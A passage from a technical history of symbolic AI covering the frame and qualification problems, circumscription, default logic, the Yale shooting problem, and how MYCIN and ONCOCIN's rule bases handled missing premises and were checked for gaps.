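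Green's Axiom 3 does not require the monkey to be next to the box before pushing it, and no axiom gives the monkey's starting position. The plan therefore has no step in which the monkey walks to the box. In a footnote, Green admitted that the axioms "leave much to be desired" and called the puzzle unrealistic. QA3 printed YES and a plan that a monkey across the room could not carry out, with no sign that anything was missing. Leaving out a statement about what stays the same is easier for the user to notice, because QA3 then fails to find a plan instead of returning a bad one.

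### The frame problem

Describing actions in Green's way requires stating what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. In another of his examples, a robot at b asks for a path to c, and the axiom has to include the fact that the robot is still at b after asking. Suppose a knowledge base covers 20 actions and 100 facts that can change, and each action changes three facts. Writing each case separately takes 60 statements about what changes and 1,940 about what doesn't. McCarthy called this difficulty the frame problem, where the "frame" is the set of relevant conditions.

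Green pointed out that, once the statements are written, the prover still has to use them to re-prove every condition it needs for each state in a possible plan. In the airport example, it would have to prove that the car is still at home after the walk, that the airport is still in the county, and so on for every later step.

A general rule can replace many separate statements. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described such a rule for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could move objects only by pushing them. Under this rule, pushing one object leaves every other object where it was. This is false whenever the pushed object bumps into another one. An exception for collisions would make the rule true, but then, before using the rule, the prover would have to show that no collision takes place.

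Green's answer was to have the robot compare the object's position with the predicted one after each push. If they differed, the robot would correct its stored model and plan again. He noted that such checks allow a simpler and less accurate set of axioms. The checks can make up for some missing premises if the robot's sensors can detect the result and the robot can still correct the mistake, for example by pushing a box again after it has gone slightly off course.

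### A boat without oars

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy took up the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition an action requires. It differs from the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. He wrote that however many conditions the rule includes, anyone can think of more.

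McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a boat that holds two people. If the missionaries are outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals eat them. How can all six get across? AI researchers usually represented each stage by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. The solution he gives takes 11 crossings.

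McCarthy asked what justifies reducing the story to three numbers. He imagined a man who hears the puzzle and suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge, though it doesn't mention one. If you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Once you deal with that, he suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

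None of this contradicts the text of the puzzle, so the man has made no logical mistake. Listing more conditions doesn't end his objections, and although it prevents some wrong answers about boats, it also leaves the program unable to answer more often. If a rule for crossing rivers doesn't mention oars, a program will try to cross in a boat without any. If the rule requires oars, a prover like QA3 can't solve the puzzle until someone adds the fact that this boat has them. Requiring the oars to be unbroken means someone must add another fact.

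Adding a final condition that nothing else prevents the crossing would not solve the problem, because the program would have to prove that condition too, and nothing in the puzzle implies it.

### Circumscription

In McCarthy's version of the rule, a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. He proposed letting the program conjecture that the only obstacles are those that follow from its premises.

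The definition takes a sentence A that contains a predicate P, such as "is a block" or "prevents the crossing". Φ stands for any other predicate, and A(Φ) is the sentence A with Φ in place of P. The circumscription of P in A is

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if Φ meets all the requirements that A places on P, and everything that is Φ is also P, then everything that is P is also Φ. P therefore applies only to the things A requires it to apply to.

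Suppose A states that a, b and c are blocks, and let Φ(x) mean "x is a, b or c". Φ meets the requirements of A, and everything that is Φ is a block, so the formula implies that a, b and c are the only blocks. If we add that d is a block, Φ no longer meets the requirements and the conclusion no longer follows, so circumscription is non-monotonic. It also avoids the contradiction that the closed-world assumption produces with "or". If A states only that a is a block or b is a block, circumscription implies that one of the two is the only block, but not which one.

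For the river, P(x) means "x prevents the crossing". If no premise implies that anything prevents it, we can let Φ be a predicate that is true of nothing. Both parts on the left of the formula are then true, so nothing prevents the crossing, and the boat can be used. If we add the premise that a leak prevents this crossing, the empty Φ no longer makes both parts true, and the program can no longer draw that conclusion.

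Circumscription rules out the sea monster objection, because the man raising it would have to give a premise from which the monster follows. It doesn't protect a program when the boat leaks and nobody has entered that fact. McCarthy said that a conclusion of this kind is correct only if we have "taken into account" all the relevant facts. In a puzzle, he added, nothing is relevant by convention beyond what the text and common sense supply, so circumscription works like a rule of inference. Someone facing the same problem at a real river should treat its result as a hypothesis and perhaps check the boat.

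Some people suggested to McCarthy that a program should use probabilities instead, since a bridge is merely improbable. He answered that we think of the normal case first, before bridges or sea monsters occur to us, and that no one can assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of. His argument explains why a program needs some assumption to start from, but it doesn't rule out using probabilities once somebody has mentioned the bridge.

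### Reiter's default rules

Raymond Reiter published another method in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980). Where McCarthy added a formula to the premises, Reiter added a new kind of rule, written

α : β / γ.

If α is established, and β is consistent with everything the program believes, then it may conclude γ. A rule for boats could be

boat(x) : usable(x) / usable(x),

so that a program takes any boat to be usable unless its other beliefs imply that it is not.

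Whether β is consistent depends on what else the program comes to believe, which may depend on other default rules. Reiter therefore defined the acceptable sets of beliefs, which he called extensions, by a test on the finished set. The test for a candidate set E starts with the known facts, adds all their logical consequences, and applies each default rule whose α has been reached and whose β is consistent with E. E is an extension if this process produces exactly E.

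A default theory may have several extensions. In a standard example, Quakers are by default pacifists, Republicans are by default not pacifists, and one man is both a Quaker and a Republican. He is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. The logic doesn't determine whether a program should pick one extension or believe only what all of them have in common.

The consistency test has the same drawback as the closed-world assumption, because a program can't always show that "not β" has no proof.

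### The Yale shooting problem

These methods also seemed to solve the frame problem. A single default rule, that facts stay the same unless an action changes them, could replace the 1,940 separate statements. In his notes, McCarthy (1985) agreed with Drew McDermott of Yale that formal non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem in its narrow sense.

In 1986, Steve Hanks and McDermott published a counterexample. Someone loads a gun, waits for a moment and then shoots a man with it. Their axioms come to this:

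```
alive(S0)
loaded(result(load, s))
if loaded(s), then ab(alive, shoot, s) and not alive(result(shoot, s))
if f(s) and not ab(f, e, s), then f(result(e, s))
```

Here result(e, s) is the situation after event e happens in situation s, and ab(f, e, s) means that e is abnormal for fact f in s, so f might not remain true afterward. The last axiom is the general default that a fact remains true after any event that is not abnormal for it. Circumscription then keeps the set of abnormalities as small as the axioms allow.

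We expect the man to die. The gun is loaded in S1, waiting doesn't change that, and the shot kills him. This takes one abnormality, since he stops being alive when he is shot. But another sequence of events also satisfies the axioms.

| Situation | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
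| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | the shot ends his life | the gun unloads during the wait |

The unintended outcome also contains exactly one abnormality. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are as small as possible, and circumscription gives no reason to prefer one. We can conclude only that either the shot killed the man or the gun unloaded itself. Reiter's rules produce two extensions, and a program that picked the wrong one would conclude that the man survives. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic.

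Adding the single premise that a loaded gun stays loaded during waiting would remove the unintended outcome, but the default was meant to make such premises unnecessary.

Researchers soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham and others suggested preferring outcomes in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This selects the intended outcome because the shot comes after the wait. But Henry Kautz pointed out that if you leave your car in a car park and find it gone two days later, a program with this preference will conclude that it disappeared just before you returned, although the thief could have come at any time.

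Vladimir Lifschitz used causes instead. In his approach, a fact changes only if some action causes the change, and circumscription applies to the list of causes. The axioms give loading and shooting effects but give waiting none, so the gun stays loaded. Reiter (1991) obtained a similar result in ordinary monotonic logic, with one axiom for each fact that can change. For the shooting example, the axioms are:

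loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)

alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after an action if that action was loading, or if the gun was loaded before, so it is loaded in S1 and S2. By the second axiom, the man is alive after an action only if he was alive before it and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun, so he is dead in S3. The knowledge base with 100 changeable facts would need 100 axioms of this kind, far fewer than the 1,940 statements about what stays the same.

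A program with negation as failure also gets the intended result from the original axioms, if we write them as clauses. To find out whether the man survives the shot, it must check whether the shot is abnormal for "alive", which depends on whether the gun is loaded in S2. The gun was loaded in S1, and no clause makes waiting abnormal for "loaded", so it is still loaded and the program can't prove that the man survives. The program never derives that the gun unloads by itself, because no clause leads to that conclusion.

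In all these repairs except Shoham's, someone has to list every cause. Reiter's "↔" resembles Clark's completed database, in which the clauses about a property define it completely. If the knowledge base includes an action for unloading the gun but the first axiom omits it, that axiom implies that the gun is still loaded after someone unloads it. The program would then predict a death that doesn't happen, and this prediction would have the same form as a correct one.

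### McDermott's critique

McDermott drew a broader conclusion from these difficulties in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He had shared the hope he associated with McCarthy and Patrick Hayes that researchers could write down commonsense knowledge in logic first and design the programs later. He argued that this order makes sense only if much of our thinking is deduction or close to it, and he had come to believe that it is not.

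Diagnosis is a good test of McCarthy's claim. A mechanic who blames a flat battery because a car won't start has not deduced this, since other faults can cause the same symptom. Similarly, no one can prove from what they know at their desk that walking to the car will get them to the airport, yet people make such plans and usually arrive.

Non-monotonic logic was meant to extend deduction to these cases, but McDermott thought the shooting problem showed how little it helped. The axioms looked natural and the intended answer was obvious, yet it took careful work to discover that the answer didn't follow from them. A simple program that works forward from one event to the next would have given the right answer at once, but then the program's procedure would do the reasoning and the logic would contribute little. McDermott concluded that researchers could not study knowledge separately from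 the programs that use it.

Defenders of logic answered that they had never claimed all thinking was deduction. Robert Moore had already argued in 1982 that logic is valuable above all for expressing incomplete knowledge. In one of Green's dialogues with QA3, for example, the user states that Smith or Jones is at work and asks whether anyone is. QA3 answers yes, Smith or Jones. A program that stores only a list of who is where cannot represent that fact. Nils Nilsson, in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1991), added that a statement in logic can be used in ways its author never foresaw, while knowledge built into a procedure is available only to that procedure. Raphael's experience with SIR supports this, since each new relation forced him to rewrite the procedures for existing ones.

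Later work supports the defenders of the logical approach on the shooting problem itself. McDermott had taken the problem as a sign that the approach was failing, but by 1991 Reiter had solved problems of this type in ordinary logic. The case also bears out part of what McCarthy had told Bar-Hillel in 1958, because the conceptual difficulty appeared in a tiny example, with three events and two changeable facts, and researchers could solve it there.

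The rest of McCarthy's prediction, that complexity would then be easy to increase, has much less support. Reiter's axioms work once someone knows all the actions that can load or unload a gun. They don't help anyone find those actions, and as McDermott argued, finding them isn't deduction. Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down commonsense knowledge by hand, tested the prediction on a much larger scale. Bar-Hillel's question about relevance also remained open. A program with perfect frame axioms and a million facts about the county would still have to work out, before the trip began, that today's roadworks on the airport road were relevant and the library's opening hours were not.

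## MYCIN: medical rules with unstated conditions

Bar-Hillel's question about relevance is easier to handle when a program covers only a small part of the world. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the 1975 version, which had 200 rules. By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. Doctors typed in the facts about each patient in response to the program's questions.

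### From a treatment back to a question

A consultation began with a single goal rule. If the patient had an organism that needed treatment, and MYCIN had also considered organisms that no laboratory culture had grown, it should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. Otherwise it should report that the patient needed no treatment. To find out whether this rule applied, MYCIN worked backward:

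1. Does any organism need treatment? One rule says yes if the organism is associated with significant disease.
2. MYCIN has no organisms on record for this patient yet, so it asks the doctor about them.
3. Is the organism significant? Five rules bear on this. According to one, it probably is if the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. Where did the sample come from? No rule can infer this, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

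This method is called backward chaining. Apart from some standard opening questions, MYCIN asked for a fact only when some rule needed it.

For laboratory results, MYCIN asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first and asked only if they gave no answer. The doctor could always type UNKNOWN, and MYCIN then ignored any rule that depended on the answer and carried on with the others.

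In 1975, MYCIN had no rules for deciding whether the dose of a drug was adequate, so it asked the doctor to decide. Shortliffe hoped to add enough rules to make such questions unnecessary. Until then, the question at least showed which conclusion MYCIN couldn't reach by itself. But if MYCIN had five rules on a subject and needed a sixth, it could still reach an answer from the five without asking the doctor about what was missing.

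### Certainty factors and a missing rule

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN stored each possible conclusion with a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1. A factor of +1 means the conclusion is definitely true, −1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against balances out.

Each rule also had a certainty factor, which came from a medical specialist. One rule has three conditions: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and aerobic (able to grow in oxygen). If all three hold, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. In Shortliffe's example, the conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN takes the lowest, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8 to get 0.48.

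If the rule had omitted the condition about oxygen, the lowest certainty would be 0.8 and the result 0.64. Leaving out a condition can therefore make a conclusion look better supported.

When two rules support the same conclusion, with strengths X and Y, MYCIN combines them by the formula

Z = X + Y(1 − X).

When two MYCIN rules support the same conclusion, the second raises its certainty part of the way from where the first left it to full certainty. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives simplified versions of two meningitis rules that show what happens when a rule is missing. Both apply when a patient has bacterial meningitis and the evidence about which bacterium is responsible is only circumstantial. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the first rule gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4 and also supports two other bacteria. If the patient is over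 17 and an alcoholic, the second rule gives *E. coli* 0.2 and *Diplococcus pneumoniae* 0.3.

Suppose a patient definitely meets all the conditions of both rules, and no other rule applies. The certainty factor for *E. coli* is

0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52.

Now delete the steroid rule.

| Rules in the knowledge base | *E. coli* | *Diplococcus pneumoniae* |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid rule and alcohol rule | 0.52 | 0.3 |
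| Alcohol rule only | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Without the deleted rule, the certainty for *E. coli* falls to 0.2, and *Diplococcus* moves ahead of it. MYCIN also treated a condition as unmet if its certainty was 0.2 or less, so any further rule that required the organism to be *E. coli* would no longer apply. The output would not show that a rule was missing, so a doctor would take 0.2 to mean that the evidence was weak. If the missing rule had counted against *E. coli*, the certainty would have been too high instead.

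The questions wouldn't reveal the omission either. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. It asks because the steroid rule depends on whether the patient is taking steroids, and a "no" would rule out a suppressed immune system and therefore steroids. If the steroid rule were missing, the doctor would never see the question unless another rule needed the same fact.

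MYCIN had an explanation facility. A doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question. After the consultation, the doctor could also ask whether MYCIN had taken steroids into account, and it would name the steroid rule. A doctor who asked the damaged program this might have discovered that no rule used steroids, but only by thinking of steroids unprompted.

Some rules made a missing rule more harmful, because they applied only when the others had reached no conclusion. Under one of these, if MYCIN has not established whether an organism grows in oxygen, and the culture is more than two days old, there is evidence of strength 0.5 for each of two types that can, because these organisms may take a long time to show up. MYCIN tried this rule last. If someone had forgotten to enter a rule that would have classified the organism as unable to grow in oxygen, MYCIN would have found no conclusion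 on record, applied the fallback rule, and stored evidence of strength 0.5 for each of the wrong types, the same kind of error as in Ben's case.

### The 1979 evaluation

MYCIN still did well on the cases it was built for, despite gaps like these. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the drugs MYCIN chose for meningitis with those chosen by human prescribers. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN, unmodified, on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

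Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. The experts first chose their own treatment for each case, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most experts, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
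|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the study shows that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists rather than better, which was still a strong result. In the three cases where its treatment lacked majority approval, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone and many of the experts preferred another drug or a combination. In one of these, four of the eight experts had also chosen penicillin alone.

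MYCIN could also tolerate a missing fact when several rules led to the same treatment. In one case, a purple rash was an important sign of meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues noted that if the rash had been absent or a doctor had overlooked it, MYCIN would still have recommended treatment for that disease because of the patient's age and spinal fluid results.

The study's design also limited how MYCIN could fail. All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so every case fell within MYCIN's subject, and someone had already read each patient's records and summarized what seemed relevant. The study tested whether MYCIN could choose a treatment from such a summary, but not what it would do with a patient whose main problem lay outside its rules.

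### McCarthy's cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy called most expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limitations.

McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera. If a doctor tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that this would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from his damaged intestines long before the two weeks were over.

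MYCIN was built to find a drug that works against a given organism, and tetracycline was a sensible answer for cholera. The rule behind it may have been true. The missing premises were that cholera drains the body of fluid, that a person can die of this within days, and that a doctor has to deal with it first. MYCIN had no way to state any of them. McCarthy listed the things its rules could refer to, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. MYCIN asked many questions about a patient but never compared one patient with another, so it would have been hard to make it learn from experience. *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1986) added that MYCIN contained no statement that bacteria grow, reproduce and pass from person to person.

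MYCIN also made no predictions. Its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, and McCarthy pointed out that it could not answer questions such as what harm penicillin might do to a particular patient. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of each treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions.

MYCIN printed a message when the doctor typed something it had no entry for. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and a user who entered a new bacterium like the one that causes it got the reply "unrecognized response". A user who entered that the patient was dead got the same reply. The message explained little, but it warned the doctor that the program could not use what he had just typed. Entering the cholera bacterium was more dangerous because MYCIN recognized the name, applied a matching rule, and gave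 a recommendation that looked like any other.

McCarthy wrote that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations. A doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. When McCarthy asked specialists whether doctors should be able to buy MYCIN for their own computers, some said yes, if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it nowhere near usable, because it had no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second view came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots. At the end of the lecture, someone asked whether the program, the physician or the patient needed common sense. McCarthy answered that with MYCIN "the physician is supposed to supply the common sense", and that it was not clear whether the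 program needed it too.

### Teaching from the rules

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, built a teaching program called GUIDON using MYCIN's rules and explanation facility. He assumed that if the rules held what the specialists knew, a medical student should be able to learn from them. He was surprised by how little he could explain to a student with them.

One problem was the order of the conditions within a rule. In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", but MYCIN checked conditions from first to last, so their order determined which questions it asked first. The alcohol rule requires first that the infection is meningitis, and only later that it is bacterial. Clancey traced such conditions through the whole rule set and found a sensible plan: establish that there is an infection, then what kind, then whether it is bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat.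 No rule contained this plan. It existed only in the order in which the rule writers had put the conditions, and MYCIN could not explain it to a student. The order of the rules themselves had no meaning, since MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them.

Other conditions only prevented silly questions. The alcohol rule requires the patient to be over 17 because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics, and a doctor would be annoyed if the program asked whether a five-year-old drinks. Clancey called this a screening clause. Nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the medical conditions, so a student might conclude that alcohol makes a person vulnerable to these bacteria only after the age of 17.

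Clancey noted that the assumption is also not always true. If a 16-year-old who drinks heavily has bacterial meningitis, MYCIN finds that the age condition fails and drops the rule without checking the alcohol condition. Unless another rule makes MYCIN ask about alcohol, the doctor has no chance to mention it. MYCIN then does not count the rule's 0.3 toward *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, and nothing in the consultation shows that a relevant fact was left out.

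The hardest problem was that nobody had recorded the reasons for the rules. Clancey's main example was the rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

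The reasoning behind it has several steps:

1. In a young child, tetracycline builds up in growing bones.
2. This discolours the child's permanent teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an unwanted change to the body.
4. So the doctor should not prescribe the drug.

MYCIN had only the child's age and the advice, not the reason connecting them. That is enough for most children. But suppose a six-year-old has an infection that will be fatal without treatment, and tetracycline is the only available drug that works. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can weigh stained teeth against the child's life and deliberately break it. MYCIN would rule out the drug just as it would for a child with a mild infection, because its rule, like the penicillin rule in Cleo's case, lacks a condition that would distinguish the two.

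Someone could add an exception for cases where no other drug will save the patient. That would cover this child, but the reason for the rule is more useful than any single exception. The reason also suggests that a pregnant woman should avoid tetracycline, because her baby's teeth are forming. This doesn't follow from a rule about patients under 8, so a program without the reason needs a separate entry for pregnancy. The reason would also help someone check the age limit. Clancey gave the limit as 7 instead of 8 when he quoted the rule in 1993, and choosing between them requires knowing when permanent teeth develop.

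Clancey described a case in which sound rules about a disease suddenly stopped fitting. *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, normally infects people who have been to the San Joaquin Valley in California. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, and patients there fell ill without having travelled to the valley. Nobody would have thought of writing a rule about the wind. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can accept this explanation at once, but a program that only connects the disease with travel cannot arrive at it.

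Writing every reason into MYCIN's rules would not necessarily have improved them. Clancey observed that experts leave out intermediate steps because these are nearly always the same, and that a doctor who reasoned through the whole mechanism each time would be slow. Making a rule more explicit can also make a program less useful. In his 1993 notes, Clancey considered the advice to ask general questions before specific ones. If the rule instead states the exact circumstances in which this advice holds, such as when the doctor is in a hurry, the program has to find out whether they apply, and it won't follow the advice in other situations where it would have helped. Adding conditions about oars to McCarthy's boat rule had a similar drawback.

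MYCIN's builders reached a similar judgement in the last chapter of their book about the project. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN performed well although its rules did not distinguish causes from definitions, statistical correlations or coincidences. For example, "Streptomycin can cause deafness" and "all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods" had the same form. This rarely mattered for choosing a drug, but it did matter to anyone who had to maintain the rules or decide when one no longer applied.

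### What the doctor supplied

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Their explanations came slowly and tentatively, so Clancey doubted that they were describing steps they consciously went through. Sociologists call such knowledge tacit, meaning that people use it without stating it and sometimes cannot state it. Harry Collins had found a clear case in the early 1970s among physicists trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built a working one.

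An interview with an expert produces something like a written description. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years observing laboratories that built expert systems, argued in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that the builders treated knowledge as something they could extract from one expert's head by asking questions. They paid much less attention to how experts actually worked, or to what colleagues and patients contributed. Her evidence comes from a small number of laboratories, but Clancey's recollections support her argument. He wrote that the MYCIN team had thought of building a knowledge base as collecting what experts already knew, and compared the builders to priests who pass on the word from above and add nothing to it. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs.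 Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

Two kinds of premise go unstated in such interviews. Some are reasons the expert learned long ago and no longer thinks about, such as the effect of tetracycline on bones. An interviewer can recover many of these with enough time, as Clancey did over many hours with the original authors when he reorganized MYCIN's rules. The others go unmentioned because everyone involved takes them for granted, such as the fact that treatment can't help a patient who has died.

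MYCIN could do without both kinds because a doctor was using it. Some of its questions required medical judgement, such as whether the patient's history was consistent with an inflammation of the epiglottis. The doctor also decided that the case was suitable for MYCIN, handled everything except the antibiotics, and could reject the advice. Collins argued more generally in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that programs of this kind seem more competent than they are because their users make up for what is missing, usually without noticing.

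That makes it hard to say how much of the success belongs to the rules. Clancey later thought he should have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find clinical cases that would defeat it and explain why it failed. This would have taught them what they had to bring to a consultation themselves. The builders had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge base in 1978. So nobody found out whether ordinary doctors would have supplied the common sense that McCarthy expected of them. A cholera patient's condition would have reminded them, but if the steroid rule was missing, a doctor would have had to notice that a question had not come up, because there were not yet programs to search a rule base for such gaps.

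## ONCOCIN and R1: finding the missing rules

Stanford researchers soon wrote such a program for ONCOCIN, a later expert system from MYCIN's group. ONCOCIN advised doctors at the university's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. Each trial had a written protocol that specified the drugs, radiation and laboratory tests, and when a doctor should change the treatment. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes the program, which went through ONCOCIN's rules and listed situations that no rule covered.

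Around the same time, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the shooting problem) was filling gaps in R1, a program that worked out how to assemble computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. He found most of the gaps by running R1 on real customer orders and asking people what it had got wrong.

### A table of combinations

Earlier tools could help find problems in the rules only after the system had made a mistake. TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis wrote for MYCIN in 1976, let an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis trace it to the rules that produced it and correct them. EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without the medical rules, could compare its results on old cases with stored correct answers. Suwa and colleagues built a checker that needed only the rules. They pointed out that even hundreds of test cases rarely guarantee a complete knowledge base, and that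 a new system may be unable to run any test until most of its rules are in place.

Each ONCOCIN rule set one value, such as a dose, for particular drugs in particular treatments. Under one rule, the dose was 75% of the previous dose if this was the first cycle of chemotherapy after an aborted one and the patient's blood counts didn't require a reduction. ONCOCIN treated every fact as true or false, without certainty factors, and used the first rule that applied. Default rules came last and set a value only when no other rule had.

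The checker worked like this:

1. Put together all the rules that set the same value for the same drug and treatment.
2. List every quantity that their conditions mention, and the values they mention for it.
3. Make a table with one row for each combination of those values.
4. Enter in each row the rules that would apply there.
5. Report a row without rules as a missing rule, a row where two ordinary rules disagree as a conflict, and a row where two ordinary rules agree as redundant.

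In the paper's main example, seven rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a treatment called CVP. Their conditions depend on three things: whether the blood counts allow a full dose, the number of the chemotherapy cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The rules mention only the value 1 for the last two, so the checker divides their values into "1" and "other". The table therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows.

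| Blood counts allow full dose | Chemotherapy cycle | Cycles since radiation | Ordinary rules | Default rule | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 1 | 80 | 76 | |
| no | 1 | 1 | 667, 67 | | redundant |
| yes | 1 | other | | 76 | |
| no | 1 | other | | | missing |
| yes | other | 1 | 82 | 76 | |
| no | other | 1 | 600, 69 | | conflict |
| yes | other | other | | 76 | |
| no | other | other | | | missing |

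Rule 80 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Rule 76, the default, raises the previous dose by 50. Rules 600 and 69 conflict because only rule 69 lowers the dose in response to the blood counts. The two empty rows are for patients with low blood counts who are not in their first cycle after radiation. For each empty row, the checker could print the missing rule in English, with all three conditions filled in and the dose left blank. The oncologist only had to supply the dose.

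This is a level 3 report, and the checker produced it without anyone having to notice a wrong answer first. The checker could also run on just the rules that a recent change affected. In this example, someone had just added one rule and deleted another.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while they were building ONCOCIN, and it suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. They didn't report how many, so it's hard to say what share of the gaps it caught. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found came from rules that someone had assigned to the wrong drug or treatment, which put the rules in the wrong table. Such a mistake can also leave a gap in the table where the rule belongs. Specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

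### Gaps that leave no empty row

The checker takes its columns from the rules, so a quantity that no rule mentions gets no column. Suppose the oncologist had never brought up blood counts. Rules 667, 67, 600 and 69 would not exist, since they all deal with low counts, and rules 80, 82 and 76 would lack their condition about them. The table would have four rows:

| Chemotherapy cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rule that applies |
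|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 |
| other | 1 | 82 |
| 1 | other | 76 |
| other | other | 76 |

Every row has a rule and no rules conflict, so the checker would find nothing wrong. But ONCOCIN would raise the dose by 50 milligrams per square metre for patients who needed a lower dose because of their blood counts. This rule set is much worse than the real one, which lacked two rules and got two warnings.

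For the same reason, the checker would probably not have noticed if MYCIN's steroid rule were missing. If no other rule in the group mentioned steroids, deleting the rule would delete the steroid column too. TEIRESIAS did look for missing conditions. It compared each new MYCIN rule with existing rules on the same subject and suggested conditions that the new rule lacked. That would help with a rule like the shortened one in Cleo's case if other rules about penicillin already mentioned bacterial infection. It can't help if nobody has written the condition down, which is the harder part of the qualification problem.

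A default can also fill a row that should be empty. If only rule 76 lacked its condition about blood counts, it would apply in all eight rows of the first table. The two warnings about missing rules would disappear, and the patients they concerned would get the higher dose.

Another of the paper's tables, for a drug called DTIC, has a similar gap. One rule gives 25% of the dose when the patient's white blood cell count is at least 1.5 thousand but below 2 thousand. Another gives 50% for a higher range, and the default is 100%. No rule covers counts below 1.5 thousand, so on these rules alone, patients with the lowest counts would get the full dose. The checker reported no problems. Presumably the protocol stopped or delayed treatment at such low counts and ONCOCIN had rules for that elsewhere, but a reader of the table would have to know this already.

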